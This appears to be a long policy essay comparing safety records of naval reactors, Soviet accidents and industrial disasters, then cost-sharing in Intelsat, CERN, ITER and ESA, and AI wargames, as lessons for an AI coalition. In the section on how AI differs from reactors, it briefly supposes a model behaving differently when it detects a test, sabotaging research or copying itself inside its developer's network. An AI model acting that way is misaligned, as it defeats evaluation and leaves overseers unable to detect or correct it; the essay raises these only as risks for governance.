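During the Cold War the American and Soviet navies both developed nuclear submarines urgently and in secret. The American programme, under Admiral Hyman Rickover, got one to sea in less than seven years. Its ships had travelled more than 179 million miles on nuclear power by April 2026, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Access anywhere, anytime* (2026). The Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program (2025) counts over 7,600 reactor-years of operation (one reactor in service for a year is one reactor-year). The World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear-Powered Ships* lists no reactor accident in the American, British or French navies.

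A clean record of that length is strong evidence of safety, but it doesn't show that the risk is zero. If accidents happened at a steady rate of 1 in 2,500 reactor-years, the Navy would have had about a 5% chance of seeing none. At that rate, the 97 reactors it operated at the end of 2024 would have an accident about every 26 years.

#### How the American programme works

Officers responsible for keeping a ship on schedule can't relax the rules for its reactor. *Safety Management of Complex, High-Hazard Organizations* (Matthews, 2004) explains that headquarters engineers make all the major technical decisions and that program managers may not trade safety for productivity. The director serves for at least eight years and is therefore likely to be in charge when the results of a shortcut appear. Before joining a ship, operators spend 24 weeks in class and another 24 weeks in further lessons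 and supervised work on a real reactor.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), on the loss of a space shuttle and its crew of seven, presented the US Navy's nuclear propulsion programme as a model for NASA. The programme's leaders ask for minority opinions, and if nobody disagrees with a proposal, managers have to look for its faults themselves. The programme also records the reason for every technical requirement, so later staff are less likely to drop one out of ignorance. By 2003 it had taught more than 5,000 people about NASA's 1986 Challenger shuttle disaster.

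Nobody knows how much each practice contributes. The reactors are small, stable and relatively simple, and much of the description comes from the programme itself. The programme has no outside licensing authority, unlike commercial reactors, but outsiders have checked some of its results. *Environmental Monitoring and Disposal of Radioactive Wastes from U.S. Naval Nuclear-Powered Ships* (Mueller, Blackburn and Gellender, 2026) reports that the ships and their bases have released less than 0.002 curies of long-lived gamma radioactivity near shore in each year since 1971, and that Environmental Protection Agency surveys agreed with the Navy's.

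USS Thresher sank in 1963 with 129 people aboard, probably after seawater leaked into the engine room. The reactor shut down, which left the submarine without its main propulsion when it needed to climb. Matthews notes that the US Navy had enforced its specifications for the reactor but treated those for the rest of the vessel as goals. Within two months of the sinking, the Navy started a safety programme called SUBSAFE, which made the rules on flooding mandatory and had independent auditors check compliance. USS Scorpion, which sank in 1968 with 99 people aboard, had not received all the upgrades and is the last nuclear submarine the Navy has lost.

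#### Soviet submarines

*Inventory and Source Term Evaluation of Russian Nuclear Power Plants for Marine Applications* (Reistad and Ølgaard, 2006) lists 110 incidents on Soviet and Russian nuclear ships, in which 415 people died. Some of the incidents were trivial, and the list is probably incomplete. Fires and explosions caused 326 of the deaths, while reactor failures and runaway chain reactions caused 35, so reactor design was not the main reason for the Soviet navy's poor record.

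In May 1968 the Soviet navy ordered the submarine K-27 to join an exercise even though its reactor's liquid-metal coolant needed cleaning, and rejected the crew's protests. Particles in the coolant blocked its flow, part of the reactor core melted and nine men died of radiation sickness.

In 1965, during refuelling, workers lifted a reactor's lid too high with the control rods still attached, and a chain reaction began. They had incorrectly placed the beam meant to limit the lift. Workers at Chazhma Bay, near Vladivostok, made nearly the same mistake in 1985, and an explosion killed ten people. Reistad and Ølgaard do not establish whether the second crew had heard of the first accident, but secrecy about accidents makes repeated mistakes more likely.

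The crew of another submarine, K-19, had prevented a possible meltdown in 1961 by improvising a cooling system, and eight people died as a result. The Soviet Union kept this secret until 1990, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Gorbachev Nominates 1961 Soviet Sub Crew for Nobel Prize* (2006). *Chazhma Bay, Russia* dates the disclosure of the 1985 explosion to 1993, though many specialists knew little about it for much longer. When the environmental group Bellona asked about the fleet's record in 2003, the head of the Russian navy still admitted only the K-19 accident (Bellona, 2003).

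Yet the Soviet state could be open when its leaders saw an advantage in it. When a Soviet submarine caught fire in the Atlantic on 3 October 1986, less than six months after Chernobyl, Moscow told Washington immediately. The National Security Archive, which published the Politburo's discussion, attributes this openness to the damage done by secrecy over Chernobyl and to an upcoming summit with President Reagan.

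### Anthrax, chemicals, oil and aircraft

In spring 1979, staff at a military plant in Sverdlovsk removed a clogged filter from an exhaust vent and did not replace it. The plant was producing anthrax, in breach of a treaty that had banned biological weapons since 1975. It ran without the filter for several hours before anyone noticed, and the wind carried spores over part of the city. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* gives the official toll as 66 deaths among 96 cases, while witnesses put the deaths at about 105.

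Soviet officials blamed infected meat, and the KGB reportedly destroyed most of the hospital records. Some capable foreigners, including the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, found the story plausible in the 1980s. President Boris Yeltsin admitted military responsibility in 1992. Meselson and colleagues then investigated at the site and showed that most victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the plant. No outside inspector could have supervised the filter, because the Soviet Union denied that the programme existed.

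| Case | Pressure for speed or savings | Who could stop the work | Harm | How long the truth stayed hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sverdlovsk, 1979 | Production for a secret arsenal | Officers at the plant | At least 66 deaths | 13 years |
| Bhopal, 1984 | Cost-cutting at a plant that was losing money | Plant managers and weak local inspectors | Thousands of deaths | Hours for the leak; the cause stayed in dispute for years |
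| Deepwater Horizon, 2010 | A well weeks behind schedule | Any worker, at least on paper; BP; a regulator that also collected oil revenue | 11 deaths and an 87-day oil spill | Over three months for the true rate of the leak |
| Boeing 737 MAX, 2018–19 | Competition with Airbus | Boeing, including employees who acted for the regulator, and the regulator itself | 346 deaths | About two weeks after the first crash for the software; about a year for messages about misleading the regulator |

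The three companies caused more deaths than the anthrax plant, and the Bhopal disaster alone killed far more people. Union Carbide's Indian subsidiary had switched off the refrigeration for a tank of toxic gas there, and other safety equipment was out of service when water got into the tank. On the Deepwater Horizon oil rig, the crew misread a pressure test whose result should have made them stop work. BP later pleaded guilty to obstructing Congress over how much oil was escaping.

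Boeing added software to the 737 MAX that could push the aircraft's nose down based on a single sensor's reading. It left the software out of pilots' manuals, partly to avoid expensive training that might have put off customers. After the first crash, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) estimated that the fleet might have about 15 fatal crashes over its lifetime without a fix, but let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on one. The second crash came less than five months after the first.

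Companies could not keep secrets for as long as armies could, because victims sued, prosecutors seized messages and legislators summoned executives. The penalties varied widely. Union Carbide settled for $470 million over the Bhopal gas leak, less than $1,000 for each of the roughly half a million people injured, while BP paid more than $60 billion over the Deepwater Horizon oil spill. A company that expects its victims to be poor people abroad may therefore have much less to fear from the law than one operating in American waters.

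### Near-misses in the US nuclear command

In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan searched the records of the American nuclear command for accidents that had almost happened. The command had never set off a bomb by accident or started a war. During the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, however, a sentry in Duluth shot at a figure climbing a fence, probably a bear, and raised the alarm for sabotage. Faulty wiring set off the wrong alarm at an airfield in Wisconsin, and pilots prepared to take off in fighters carrying nuclear weapons before an officer stopped them on the runway.

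Sagan also found that adding safeguards could create new dangers. In 1968 the Air Force kept a bomber flying near its radar station at Thule, in Greenland, so that if the station suddenly went silent, the crew could report whether the Soviets had attacked. The bomber crashed a few miles away with four hydrogen bombs aboard. If it had hit the station, or if one of the bombs had exploded, the accident might have looked to commanders like the attack that the flight was there to confirm or rule out.

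Sagan's conclusion supports normal accident theory, which the sociologist Charles Perrow developed after Three Mile Island. Perrow argued that accidents are inevitable in systems whose parts interact in unexpected ways (complexity) and whose failures spread before anyone can intervene (tight coupling). In *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island*, he called the industry's fixes, such as better training and equipment, useful, "if minor, steps".

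Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, reached a more hopeful view by observing aircraft carriers, air traffic control and nuclear plants, which they called high-reliability organisations. These organisations train constantly, reward people for reporting errors, keep backups, and let the person closest to the problem decide in an emergency. On an aircraft carrier, for example, even a junior sailor can halt flight operations.

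The two sides can interpret the same disaster-free record differently. Suppose an organisation has had 20 near-misses that were stopped only by the last safeguard. If that safeguard fails 5% of the time, the organisation had only a 36% chance of avoiding disaster all 20 times, so it was lucky. If the safeguard fails 0.1% of the time, the chance was 98%, and the system worked much as it should. Investigators can't distinguish the two cases by counting disasters, so they need honest records of near-misses. Sagan found that the military often had reasons to hide near-misses or to treat them as proof that its safeguards worked.

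Other critics think the Berkeley researchers measured the wrong thing. Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2015), in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, fault both schools for vague concepts and for confusing reliability with safety. A part may reliably do what its designers specified and still be dangerous, as when Boeing's software responded to a bad sensor reading much as designed. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, argue that the hopeful findings have limited use for complex, high-risk systems.

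In practice, the two schools disagree less than they seem to. Matthews observes that both consider strong management necessary, though not necessarily sufficient, to reduce the risk of catastrophe. Sagan's evidence is a good reason to distrust an organisation that offers only its lack of disasters as proof of safety. But the two navies differ too much for luck to explain it, so management can evidently reduce the risk greatly even if it can't remove it.

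### Whether ownership explains the pattern

Most of the military accidents in this section stayed at least partly secret for 8 to 40 years, whereas companies could usually keep theirs hidden for only days or months. The military exceptions were accidents that governments could not hide. Britain had to destroy contaminated milk after the Windscale fire, and the US Navy lost 129 people aboard the submarine Thresher.

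Whether a military or a company runs a hazardous technology is a poor guide to the harm it causes. Military programmes account for both the best reactor record, that of Rickover's naval programme, and some of the worst accidents. Companies caused both Three Mile Island and Bhopal. There was urgency in nearly every accident, but also in Rickover's programme, so urgency makes an accident more likely but not inevitable.

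An outside regulator helps only if it is independent and knows what to look for. The regulators of Fukushima and Deepwater Horizon had conflicting duties, and the FAA had delegated much of its checking to Boeing. Even the well-staffed US Nuclear Regulatory Commission overlooked a hole in the steel lid of the Davis-Besse reactor. By 2002 acid had eaten through more than 6 inches of steel, leaving only a thin lining to contain the pressure. Matthews reports that the plant had been considered the best performer in its region.

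The factor that best fits the cases is whether someone technically competent could stop the work without depending on the people in a hurry. The American naval reactor programme had such people, even though it had no outside regulator. K-27's crew knew about the danger but lacked the authority to stop the work. NASA's safety offices had formal authority but got much of their money from the programmes they were checking. The Columbia board contrasted this with the Aerospace Corporation, a nonprofit that checks US Air Force rockets without schedule or cost pressure. Those rockets failed 2.9% of the time, against 14.6% for commercial ones. The rockets and missions differed, so the checks may explain only part of the gap.

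This explanation relies partly on hindsight, because after a disaster it is easy to find someone whom managers should have obeyed. It also overlaps with ownership, since a state can exempt its own projects from outside checks more easily than a company can, and it can classify the evidence. The Barrier Removal Board in Hegseth's memo exists to waive requirements that slow deployment, which moves the War Department away from Rickover's model. Among the companies, OpenAI's safety committee can stop a release, a power that the auditors in the White House accord lack.

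### How AI differs from reactors and aircraft

An error in an AI model exists in every copy of it. Suppose 1,000 different machines each have an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of failing in a year. There is about a 63% chance that at least one will fail, but almost no chance that ten will. If 1,000 copies of a model instead share a single flaw with the same chance of appearing, the average number of failures is still one, but there is a 0.1% chance that all 1,000 fail together. The 737 MAX had a similar weakness, because all of the nearly 400 aircraft then in service ran the same software.

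Corrections can spread just as fast. A developer that runs a model on its own computers can withdraw it from every user within minutes, while the 737 MAX was grounded in the United States for 20 months. But developers can't withdraw published weights or delivered copies, such as the Pentagon's Claude.

AI also has no long operating record. To match the evidence for American naval reactors, a developer would need about 7,600 years of independent experience without a serious accident. Running 7,600 copies for one year would not provide it, because the copies share the same flaws and face the same unusual events. Developers also replace their models too quickly to build a record. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra about two months after GPT-6 Astra, and a new model can fail in ways that the old one didn't. Tests can't fully make up for this, since a model may behave differently when it detects a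 test.

Accidents inside an AI company may also be easier to hide. Radioactive dust on a worker's shoes alerted a Swedish power station to Chernobyl, and the pattern of deaths in Sverdlovsk pointed to the anthrax plant. A model that sabotages research or copies itself within its developer's network might leave traces only in computer logs. The developer, or the state that owns the project, would decide who could read those logs.

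## How Intelsat, CERN and ITER divided costs, work and gains

Governments that wanted to own an AI together would have to agree on who pays for it, whose companies get the work and who benefits. Governments have reached such agreements for other expensive technologies. Intelsat, founded in 1964, ran the first global communications satellite system. CERN has studied subatomic particles near Geneva since 1954. ITER is building an experimental fusion reactor in the south of France. The European Space Agency (ESA) develops satellites and rockets for its member states.

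| Project | How members share the cost | Who gets the work | What members receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelsat | By their use of the satellites | The best bidder | Satellite service, a return on capital, some inventions |
| CERN | By national income | Usually the cheapest adequate bidder | Use of the laboratory; the results are public |
| ITER | By negotiated shares | Mostly each member's own firms | Equal access to the knowledge for research |
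| ESA | By national income for core activities, by choice for the rest | Firms in each country, roughly in proportion to its payments | Contracts, data and technology |

### Intelsat's shares and votes

Intelsat's negotiators set each founding country's quota in proportion to its estimated international telephone traffic. The quota determined the country's share of the costs and returns, and its votes. The founding treaty, reprinted in Her Majesty's Stationery Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966), put the cost of the first system at $200 million. The American quota of 61% came to $122 million, and Britain's 8.4% to $16.8 million.

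The initial American share appears to have been 61.0%, not the 60.1% given in Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), because the treaty's 19 quotas add up to 100% only with the higher figure. Countries that joined later could hold at most 17% between them, and the founders' quotas shrank in proportion to make room. The American share could therefore fall no lower than 83% of 61.0%, or about 50.6% (Forethought gives 50.5%). From 60.1%, it could have fallen to 49.9%, and the United States would have lost its majority.

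A new treaty, which took effect in February 1973, based members' shares on measured use instead of forecasts. The United Nations' *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (1981) required each member's investment to match its percentage of all use. Intelsat recalculated the shares every March from the charges that members had recently paid. A member whose share rose bought the difference from members whose shares fell. If the system was worth $500 million, for example, a member that went from 5% to 6% paid $5 million. Even a member that didn't use the satellites had to hold a 0.05% share.

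The new treaty also limited any board member to 40% of the votes, however much its country used the system. The other members divided any votes above that limit equally. The limit applied only to votes, so a heavy user could still own more than 40% of the system and collect the returns.

### What Intelsat's members received

Intelsat's charges covered its running costs, repaid the members' capital and gave them a return on it. From 1973 the board had to keep that return close to the cost of borrowing on world markets, with an allowance for risk, so members could not expect large profits.

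Intelsat worked much like a cooperative owned by its customers. A member with 10% of the use paid 10% of the charges and received about 10% of the returns, so high prices moved little money between members. Every user, including countries that had not joined, paid the same rate for the same type of service.

Under Intelsat's 1964 terms, members and their companies could use inventions that came directly from work done under Intelsat's contracts without paying royalties, but only to make or use equipment for Intelsat's own system. The terms excluded inventions related to rockets. Forethought describes broader terms, under which members had free access to all inventions and technical information.

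Intelsat awarded contracts to the firms that offered the best equipment at the best price. If several bids were comparable in quality, price and delivery time, it tried to spread the work among members in proportion to their quotas. The 1973 treaty dropped this tie-breaker and required Intelsat to choose among equally good bids in whatever way encouraged worldwide competition. American companies, mainly Hughes and TRW, built the early satellites, so a European government could pay its full share while its country's firms got little of the work.

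### Why the United States shared its lead

The United States could have built the satellite system alone. Congress had created a private company, COMSAT, to run it. COMSAT raised $200 million by selling shares, and it had ordered the first satellite before any other country signed the treaty. Forethought finds that the United States committed to an international system without consulting its future partners or facing substantial pressure from them.

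The main reason was the Cold War. The Soviet Union had put the first satellite and the first person into space, but the United States was ahead in communications satellites and wanted a quick success. It also hoped to win over newly independent countries by connecting them to the rest of the world. Grosselin argues, in an article on satellites and American strategy, that three administrations put cooperation with these countries ahead of short-term economic gain.

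A commercial leader might have chosen differently. AT&T, which carried almost all of America's international calls, wanted to build its own system. Most of the traffic was between the United States and Europe, so AT&T had little commercial reason to serve poor countries. It was also working on satellites in lower orbits, which needed more expensive ground stations. Through Intelsat, the government got high-orbit satellites that worked with cheaper stations. In this case a state with a technological lead shared it more widely than a firm would have, because the state was competing for allies rather than customers.

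The United States also needed its partners, since a satellite call requires a ground station at each end. In a position paper for talks in Rome in February 1964, published in the State Department's *Energy, Diplomacy, and Global Issues*, American officials considered some European participation desirable if the system was to be commercially viable. They thought American bargaining power might be at its peak in the early years, while the United States had a monopoly on suitable rockets. They expected the Europeans to accept American management at first if given assurances about the permanent organisation.

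The two sides made roughly that bargain. The United States got a majority and COMSAT managed the system, but the treaty was temporary and committed its members to negotiate a permanent one. Under the permanent treaty of 1973, the United States lost its majority and COMSAT was to hand over management within six years. MacAskill's proposed AGI project would start similarly, with a 52% American stake.

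#### What the United States kept

The United States shared satellite service more freely than the technology needed to provide it. *Policy Concerning U.S. Assistance in the Development of Foreign Communications Satellite Capabilities* (Rostow, 1967) allowed American officials to refuse to supply satellites, rockets, detailed drawings, manufacturing techniques or launches to a country that would use them in ways that conflicted with the idea of a single global system. They still had to share the inventions promised in 1964.

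When France and West Germany wanted an American rocket to launch their Symphonie communications satellites in the 1970s, the United States agreed only on the condition that they not use the satellites commercially. European governments took this restriction as a reason to build their own rocket, Ariane, which later won a large share of the world's commercial launches.

The United States also kept its military communications separate, partly because its partners insisted. In 1964 the Pentagon considered a deal with COMSAT that would have reserved about half of the system's capacity for the US government. Sweden and Austria reportedly said they could not join such a system. General James O'Connell, President Johnson's adviser on telecommunications, warned that the deal would make America's support for a peaceful global system look hypocritical. The Pentagon built its own satellites instead.

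### How Intelsat fared

Intelsat launched its first satellite in April 1965. Its founders had aimed for basic global coverage in late 1967 but achieved it in 1969, in time to broadcast the moon landing. The American government helped to widen the network through a White House directive, *U.S. Assistance in the Early Establishment of Communications Satellite Service* (1966), which instructed officials to encourage the construction of ground stations in less developed countries. The Soviet Union set up a rival, Intersputnik, in 1971, but it stayed small.

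Competition from national and regional satellites, and later from fibre-optic cables, weakened the arrangement. Intelsat had to cut prices on busy routes between rich countries, and because it charged everyone the same rate, poor countries' prices had to fall too. With the Cold War over, the United States also had less reason to use satellites to win other countries' support. The members privatised Intelsat in 2001. Its sharing rules had lasted almost four decades, but they depended on a near-monopoly and on a powerful member with a political motive to be generous.

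### CERN: payment by income, results for everyone

Under CERN's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953), members pay in proportion to their average national income over three years. CERN's council can limit any country's share and reduce the bill for a poor member. A country that joins late also makes a special payment towards equipment the others have already bought. Each member has one vote, so Germany, which pays about a fifth of the budget, has the same voting power as Bulgaria.

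CERN must not do military work, and it must publish its results or otherwise make them generally available. A member can still withhold its own information if it thinks sharing it would harm its security. Members have little reason to fight over profits, because CERN isn't meant to make any.

When results are published, countries that pay nothing can benefit as much as members do. Tim Berners-Lee invented the World Wide Web at CERN in 1989, and in 1993 CERN put the software in the public domain. Many of the companies that made the most money from it were American, although the United States has never been a CERN member. The gains went to the countries with the best software firms and the most investors.

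### ITER: payment in parts, knowledge for members

ITER's members are the European Union (through its nuclear agency, Euratom), China, India, Japan, South Korea, Russia and the United States. The EU pays five elevenths of the construction cost, about 45%, and each of the others pays one eleventh, about 9%. The treaty, *Agreement on the Establishment of the ITER International Fusion Energy Organization* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2006), leaves these shares to a separate document on cost sharing. The EU pays more partly because the reactor is in France, where much of the construction work and many of the jobs are.

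ITER's members make most of their contributions in components. India, for instance, built the cryostat, the steel vessel that surrounds the reactor. A government therefore spends most of its contribution at home, which makes the project easier to defend to taxpayers. The members agreed in advance how much credit each component would earn. If a component costs twice its agreed value to build, the member that owes it pays the difference and gets no extra credit, so a 9% share of the agreed value may be more or less than 9% of the money spent.

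ITER's members agreed to share the scientific and technological benefits equally, however much each one pays. According to ITER, members license inventions from the project to one another royalty-free for publicly sponsored fusion research, so a country that pays 9% gets the same research rights as the EU. A company that wanted to sell fusion power might need to make a commercial arrangement.

#### Delays and rising costs

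In 2006 ITER's members expected to switch on the reactor in 2016, at a construction cost of about €5 billion. A plan adopted in 2016 moved the start to 2025. Under the schedule ITER presented in July 2024, research begins in 2034 and experiments with the fuel a power station would use in 2039. The estimated cost has risen to more than €20 billion, though nobody knows the exact total because each member pays its own manufacturers.

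Some of the delay came from the pandemic and from the difficulty of building a kind of machine that nobody had built before. Having members contribute components made the delay worse, because manufacturers on different continents make parts that must fit together to within millimetres, and ITER's managers in France do not employ or pay most of those manufacturers. The arrangement spreads industrial experience, because several members learn to make the same difficult parts, but it also means paying to set up production several times.

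### ESA's rule for returning contracts

ESA tries to return each country's money to that country's companies, a policy called geographical return. To measure this, it divides a country's share of the contracts by its share of the payments. If a country pays 10% and its firms win 8% of the work, the result is 0.8, and ESA looks for ways to bring it closer to 1. Work that teaches a company something valuable counts for more than routine work.

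Suppose the best firms would charge €1 billion for a programme, and spreading the work among member countries raises the price by 10%. A country that covers 20% of the cost pays an extra €20 million, but its firms get €220 million of contracts. If they would have won only €50 million in open competition, their government will probably consider this a good deal despite the higher total cost.

The rule helps explain why small countries with little space industry keep paying. It also protects weak suppliers and splits production among many factories. Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister, recommended phasing it out in a 2024 report on European competitiveness. Intelsat's 1964 rule was milder, since a member's payments mattered only when bids were equally good.

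### One budget under three rules

An example with three invented countries shows how much the choice of rule matters. Ardania accounts for 60% of the joint system's use but only 35% of the three countries' combined income. Belmark, which is rich, has 30% of the use and 60% of the income. Corvia, which is small and poor, has 10% of the use and 5% of the income. Together they spend 1,000 on the project, which later earns a profit of 300 from customers in other countries.

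Under the usage rule, each country pays and receives profits in proportion to its use, as in Intelsat. Under the income rule, payments and profits are both based on national income. CERN shares its costs this way, and would divide any money left over from a finished programme in proportion to what members had paid. Under the equal-knowledge rule, payments are also based on national income, but each country receives the same knowledge and earns a third of the profit from it.

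| Country | Usage rule | Income rule | Equal-knowledge rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ardania | Pays 600, gets 180: net cost 420 | Pays 350, gets 105: net cost 245 | Pays 350, gets 100: net cost 250 |
| Belmark | Pays 300, gets 90: net cost 210 | Pays 600, gets 180: net cost 420 | Pays 600, gets 100: net cost 500 |
| Corvia | Pays 100, gets 30: net cost 70 | Pays 50, gets 15: net cost 35 | Pays 50, gets 100: net gain 50 |

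Each country prefers a different rule. Ardania does best under the income rule, because Belmark pays for much of what Ardania uses. Belmark does best under the usage rule and Corvia under the equal-knowledge rule. The table includes only money, though all three countries also get to use the system.

Corvia's gain depends on having companies that can turn the knowledge into products. If only Ardania has such companies, it earns the whole 300 and its net cost falls from 250 to 50, while Belmark's net cost is 600 and Corvia's is 50. Equal access to knowledge can therefore produce very unequal gains, as the history of the Web suggests. With AI, the countries with the most chips and electricity would probably gain most.

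### Safety reviews at CERN

Before CERN started its Large Hadron Collider in 2008, some people feared that its collisions might create tiny black holes or other objects that could destroy the Earth. CERN had physicists review the danger in 2003 and 2008. They argued mainly that cosmic rays have been hitting the Earth with at least as much energy for billions of years without destroying it.

The argument has a gap, because a black hole made by a cosmic ray would pass through the planet, while one made in a collider might move slowly enough to stay. So physicists also looked at white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to have stopped even the fast black holes. Old stars of both kinds still exist, and the reviewers concluded that the collider was safe.

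The physics was persuasive, but the procedure gave outsiders little power. Most of the physicists who wrote the 2008 review worked at CERN, and a committee that advises CERN endorsed it. Opponents sued in Hawaii, where a federal court ruled that it had no jurisdiction.

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg pointed out in 2010 that an estimate of a tiny risk is only as trustworthy as the argument behind it. Suppose physicists put the risk at one in a billion, but one in 10,000 such arguments contains a serious mistake, and the true risk in those cases is one in 1,000. The chance of a mistake then adds a risk of one in ten million, 100 times the calculated figure.

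The reviews found no reason to stop, so CERN gave up nothing. They are evidence that a coalition will examine a danger that frightens the public, but not that it would abandon a machine it had spent billions on if a review found the danger was real. The collider did have a more ordinary accident nine days after it started, when a faulty electrical connection damaged dozens of magnets. Repairs took more than a year.

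### The halt at ITER

ITER's members gave an outside authority the power to stop their work. Their treaty requires ITER to follow French rules on nuclear safety, licensing, public health and the environment, despite its immunities as an international organisation.

In early 2022 the French nuclear regulator refused to let ITER start welding together the sections of the reactor's main vessel. It wanted better evidence that the shielding would protect people from radiation and that the foundations could bear the machine's weight. It was also concerned that some sections had arrived slightly out of shape. ITER then had to repair those sections and cracked cooling pipes. Welding would have been very hard to undo, so the repairs would probably have been much more difficult if it had gone ahead.

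Among these projects, this is the best example of a coalition holding back for safety, although the regulator made the decision and the members only had to accept it. As in Rickover's naval programme, someone competent could stop the work. The regulator acted before an irreversible step, at a point everyone knew in advance. An AI coalition could set similar checkpoints before a large training run or before letting a new model do research.

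However, ITER's choice was easier than an AI project's would be. No rival was about to finish an equivalent reactor, so by waiting the members lost time and money but no military advantage. The French regulator could also measure the steel and calculate the weight, whereas tests of an AI's goals are much less conclusive.

### What an AI coalition could copy

Intelsat carried its members' calls without teaching them to build rockets. This separation of service from technology is probably its most useful feature for an AI coalition. The coalition could let members use a model on its own computers without giving them the weights. It could also hire a private developer to run the project, as Intelsat hired COMSAT, and give contracts to the best bidders. ESA's method would be worse in a race, because it accepts higher costs in return for political support.

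An AI coalition would need to adjust Intelsat's method of sharing by use. Governments could not easily inflate international telephone traffic, because it depended on how much people wanted to talk. With AI, a government could set millions of agents to work and claim a larger share of the votes and profits, which would reward members for deploying the AI quickly. The coalition could avoid this by counting only what ordinary customers pay for, and by capping votes as Intelsat did.

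Intelsat also had no formula for enormous profits, because its charges were meant to produce a normal return. An AI project might need rates that rise with profits, like those in the windfall clause. Forethought thinks larger benefits could make agreement easier, since even a small share would be worth a great deal. It also thinks larger benefits make it more important to share with countries outside the project, so that members don't become overwhelmingly powerful.

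#### Knowledge that members can copy

An AI coalition that published all its results, as CERN does, would give away its lead. Giving every member equal access, as ITER does, would also put the lead at risk. A member could leave with the model weights and keep using them, whereas a country that left Intelsat could not take a satellite with it.

Military use is also harder to separate from civilian use with AI. CERN can ban military work, and the Pentagon could launch its own military satellites. But the same AI model might help run a hospital and plan an air raid, and other members might not be able to tell how it was being used. Even with satellites, Forethought notes, American export rules made it hard for Intelsat to get technical information from military systems. Forethought suggests giving a few trusted founders full access and everyone else more limited access. It adds that AI might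 eventually help check that members weren't using the model for military purposes.

#### Bargaining with a leader that is pulling ahead

Allies have more to offer the United States now than in the 1960s. For Intelsat, Washington needed their ground stations and their agreement on radio frequencies, but it already had the technology. For AI, it needs their chips and chip-making machines. Forethought expects this to win the allies better terms but slow the negotiations, since they can hold out.

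Slow negotiation and construction could be a serious problem for an AI coalition. Intelsat's founders took two years to go from an American law to a treaty, which was fast for an international organisation but nearly eight times the current 93-day gap between the best closed and open-weight models. A coalition with delays like ITER's would be obsolete before it trained a model.

Intelsat's temporary treaty saved time, but it worked because everyone expected the American lead to shrink. The United States could promise to renegotiate because it would have lost influence anyway, and the Europeans could wait because their position would improve. If an AI lead grows by itself, the leader has less reason to make such a promise, so allies would do better to insist on permanent terms at the start.

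## Simulation games and opinion surveys about who should hold advanced AI

Several groups have run games in which players stand in for governments and companies to explore how an AI lead might be handled. Pollsters have also asked the public whom they would trust with advanced AI.

### A game about racing to advanced AI

Intelligence Rising is a role-playing game that usually has four teams. Two play states, such as the United States and China, and two play technology companies, such as Google and Baidu. In each turn, a team divides its research effort among technologies on a chart that shows which discoveries depend on others. It also takes two policy actions that it invents itself. For example, a government could try to nationalise a company. The teams commit to their moves before learning what the others chose. A facilitator then works out the results, partly from scores for each team's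 budget and its military, diplomatic and cyber power.

*Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) draws lessons from 43 games, almost 200 hours of play, held between September 2020 and July 2024. A specialist interviewed the three senior facilitators about the patterns they had noticed. The facilitators reported that races were destabilising and that companies' interests were hard to reconcile with those of states. They also said that international agreements kept emerging but were often fragile, that cybersecurity was very important, and that an unexpected crisis could change the course of a game.

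Friction between companies and states makes nationalisation a plausible move, but the games can't show how often a real government would attempt it. Some of the secrecy comes from the rules, which hide each team's current moves until everyone has committed. No team represents a coalition, which can form only if rivals agree to cooperate partway through a race. The game therefore tests how hard it is to create a coalition under pressure, and shows little about how an established one would use a lead.

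Gruetzemacher and colleagues include people who designed and ran the game. One of its purposes is to make players aware of catastrophic risks from AI, so its results are weak independent evidence that racing is dangerous. They are more useful for showing why agreements break down once players have decided they want them.

### RAND's games about crises near AGI

RAND's "Day After AGI" games put players in the US government during a crisis. Girven, of RAND, counts 52 two-hour runs of nine scenarios, totaling more than 1,400 player hours, or about 13 players a run. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* now puts the number of runs in the hundreds.

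In a scenario called Two Moonshots, American intelligence agencies report that China will spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, a leading American company says its AI has passed a threshold it regards as AGI, and asks for direct government support. Someone playing the national security adviser leads the players' debate over what to recommend to the president.

*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of a simulation game. Players who worried most about falling behind China wanted to speed up American development or hinder China's, while those who worried most about safety were willing to give up some of the American advantage to reach an understanding with China. Players who thought AGI would give the first country to build it a lasting advantage favoured more aggressive action, which would have meant bypassing the government's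 normal procedures.

The players all had the same briefing, so much of their disagreement came from what they already believed. A security state's conduct may therefore depend heavily on who advises it. The players also wanted the government to be able to verify the company's claim independently. They discussed giving AI companies access to sensitive or even classified data, which would make it harder to distinguish the company from the state as the AI's owner.

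### When the government has backed the developer

Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026), in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, ran a different scenario with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each country, 15 to 20 officials played cabinet members. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional frontier model, for large-scale cyberattacks, and the players' government had publicly backed and funded the model's developer.

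The officials had no reliable way to assess the model and had to depend on the developer's account of its risks. They also found it hard to act against the company, because that meant admitting a failure of government and damaging a national asset. Fukushima's regulator had a similar conflict of interest. When a state invests in an AI company to gain influence over it, as Britain plans to, the investment may also make the state reluctant to use that influence.

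In the second turn, another developer released an open-weight model that was just as capable and had few safeguards. Any control the government had over FlowGPT's developer was now of little use. The officials wanted help from other countries, but international negotiations were too slow for the crisis. They concluded that governments should agree in advance on what counts as an emergency and set up ways to cooperate quickly.

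### What a game can reveal

Girven describes the aim of RAND's games as "not prediction but preparedness", which is a fair account of what they can do. A game can expose a problem that looks minor on paper, such as the embarrassment of acting against a company the government has funded, or show that nobody knows who has the authority to decide.

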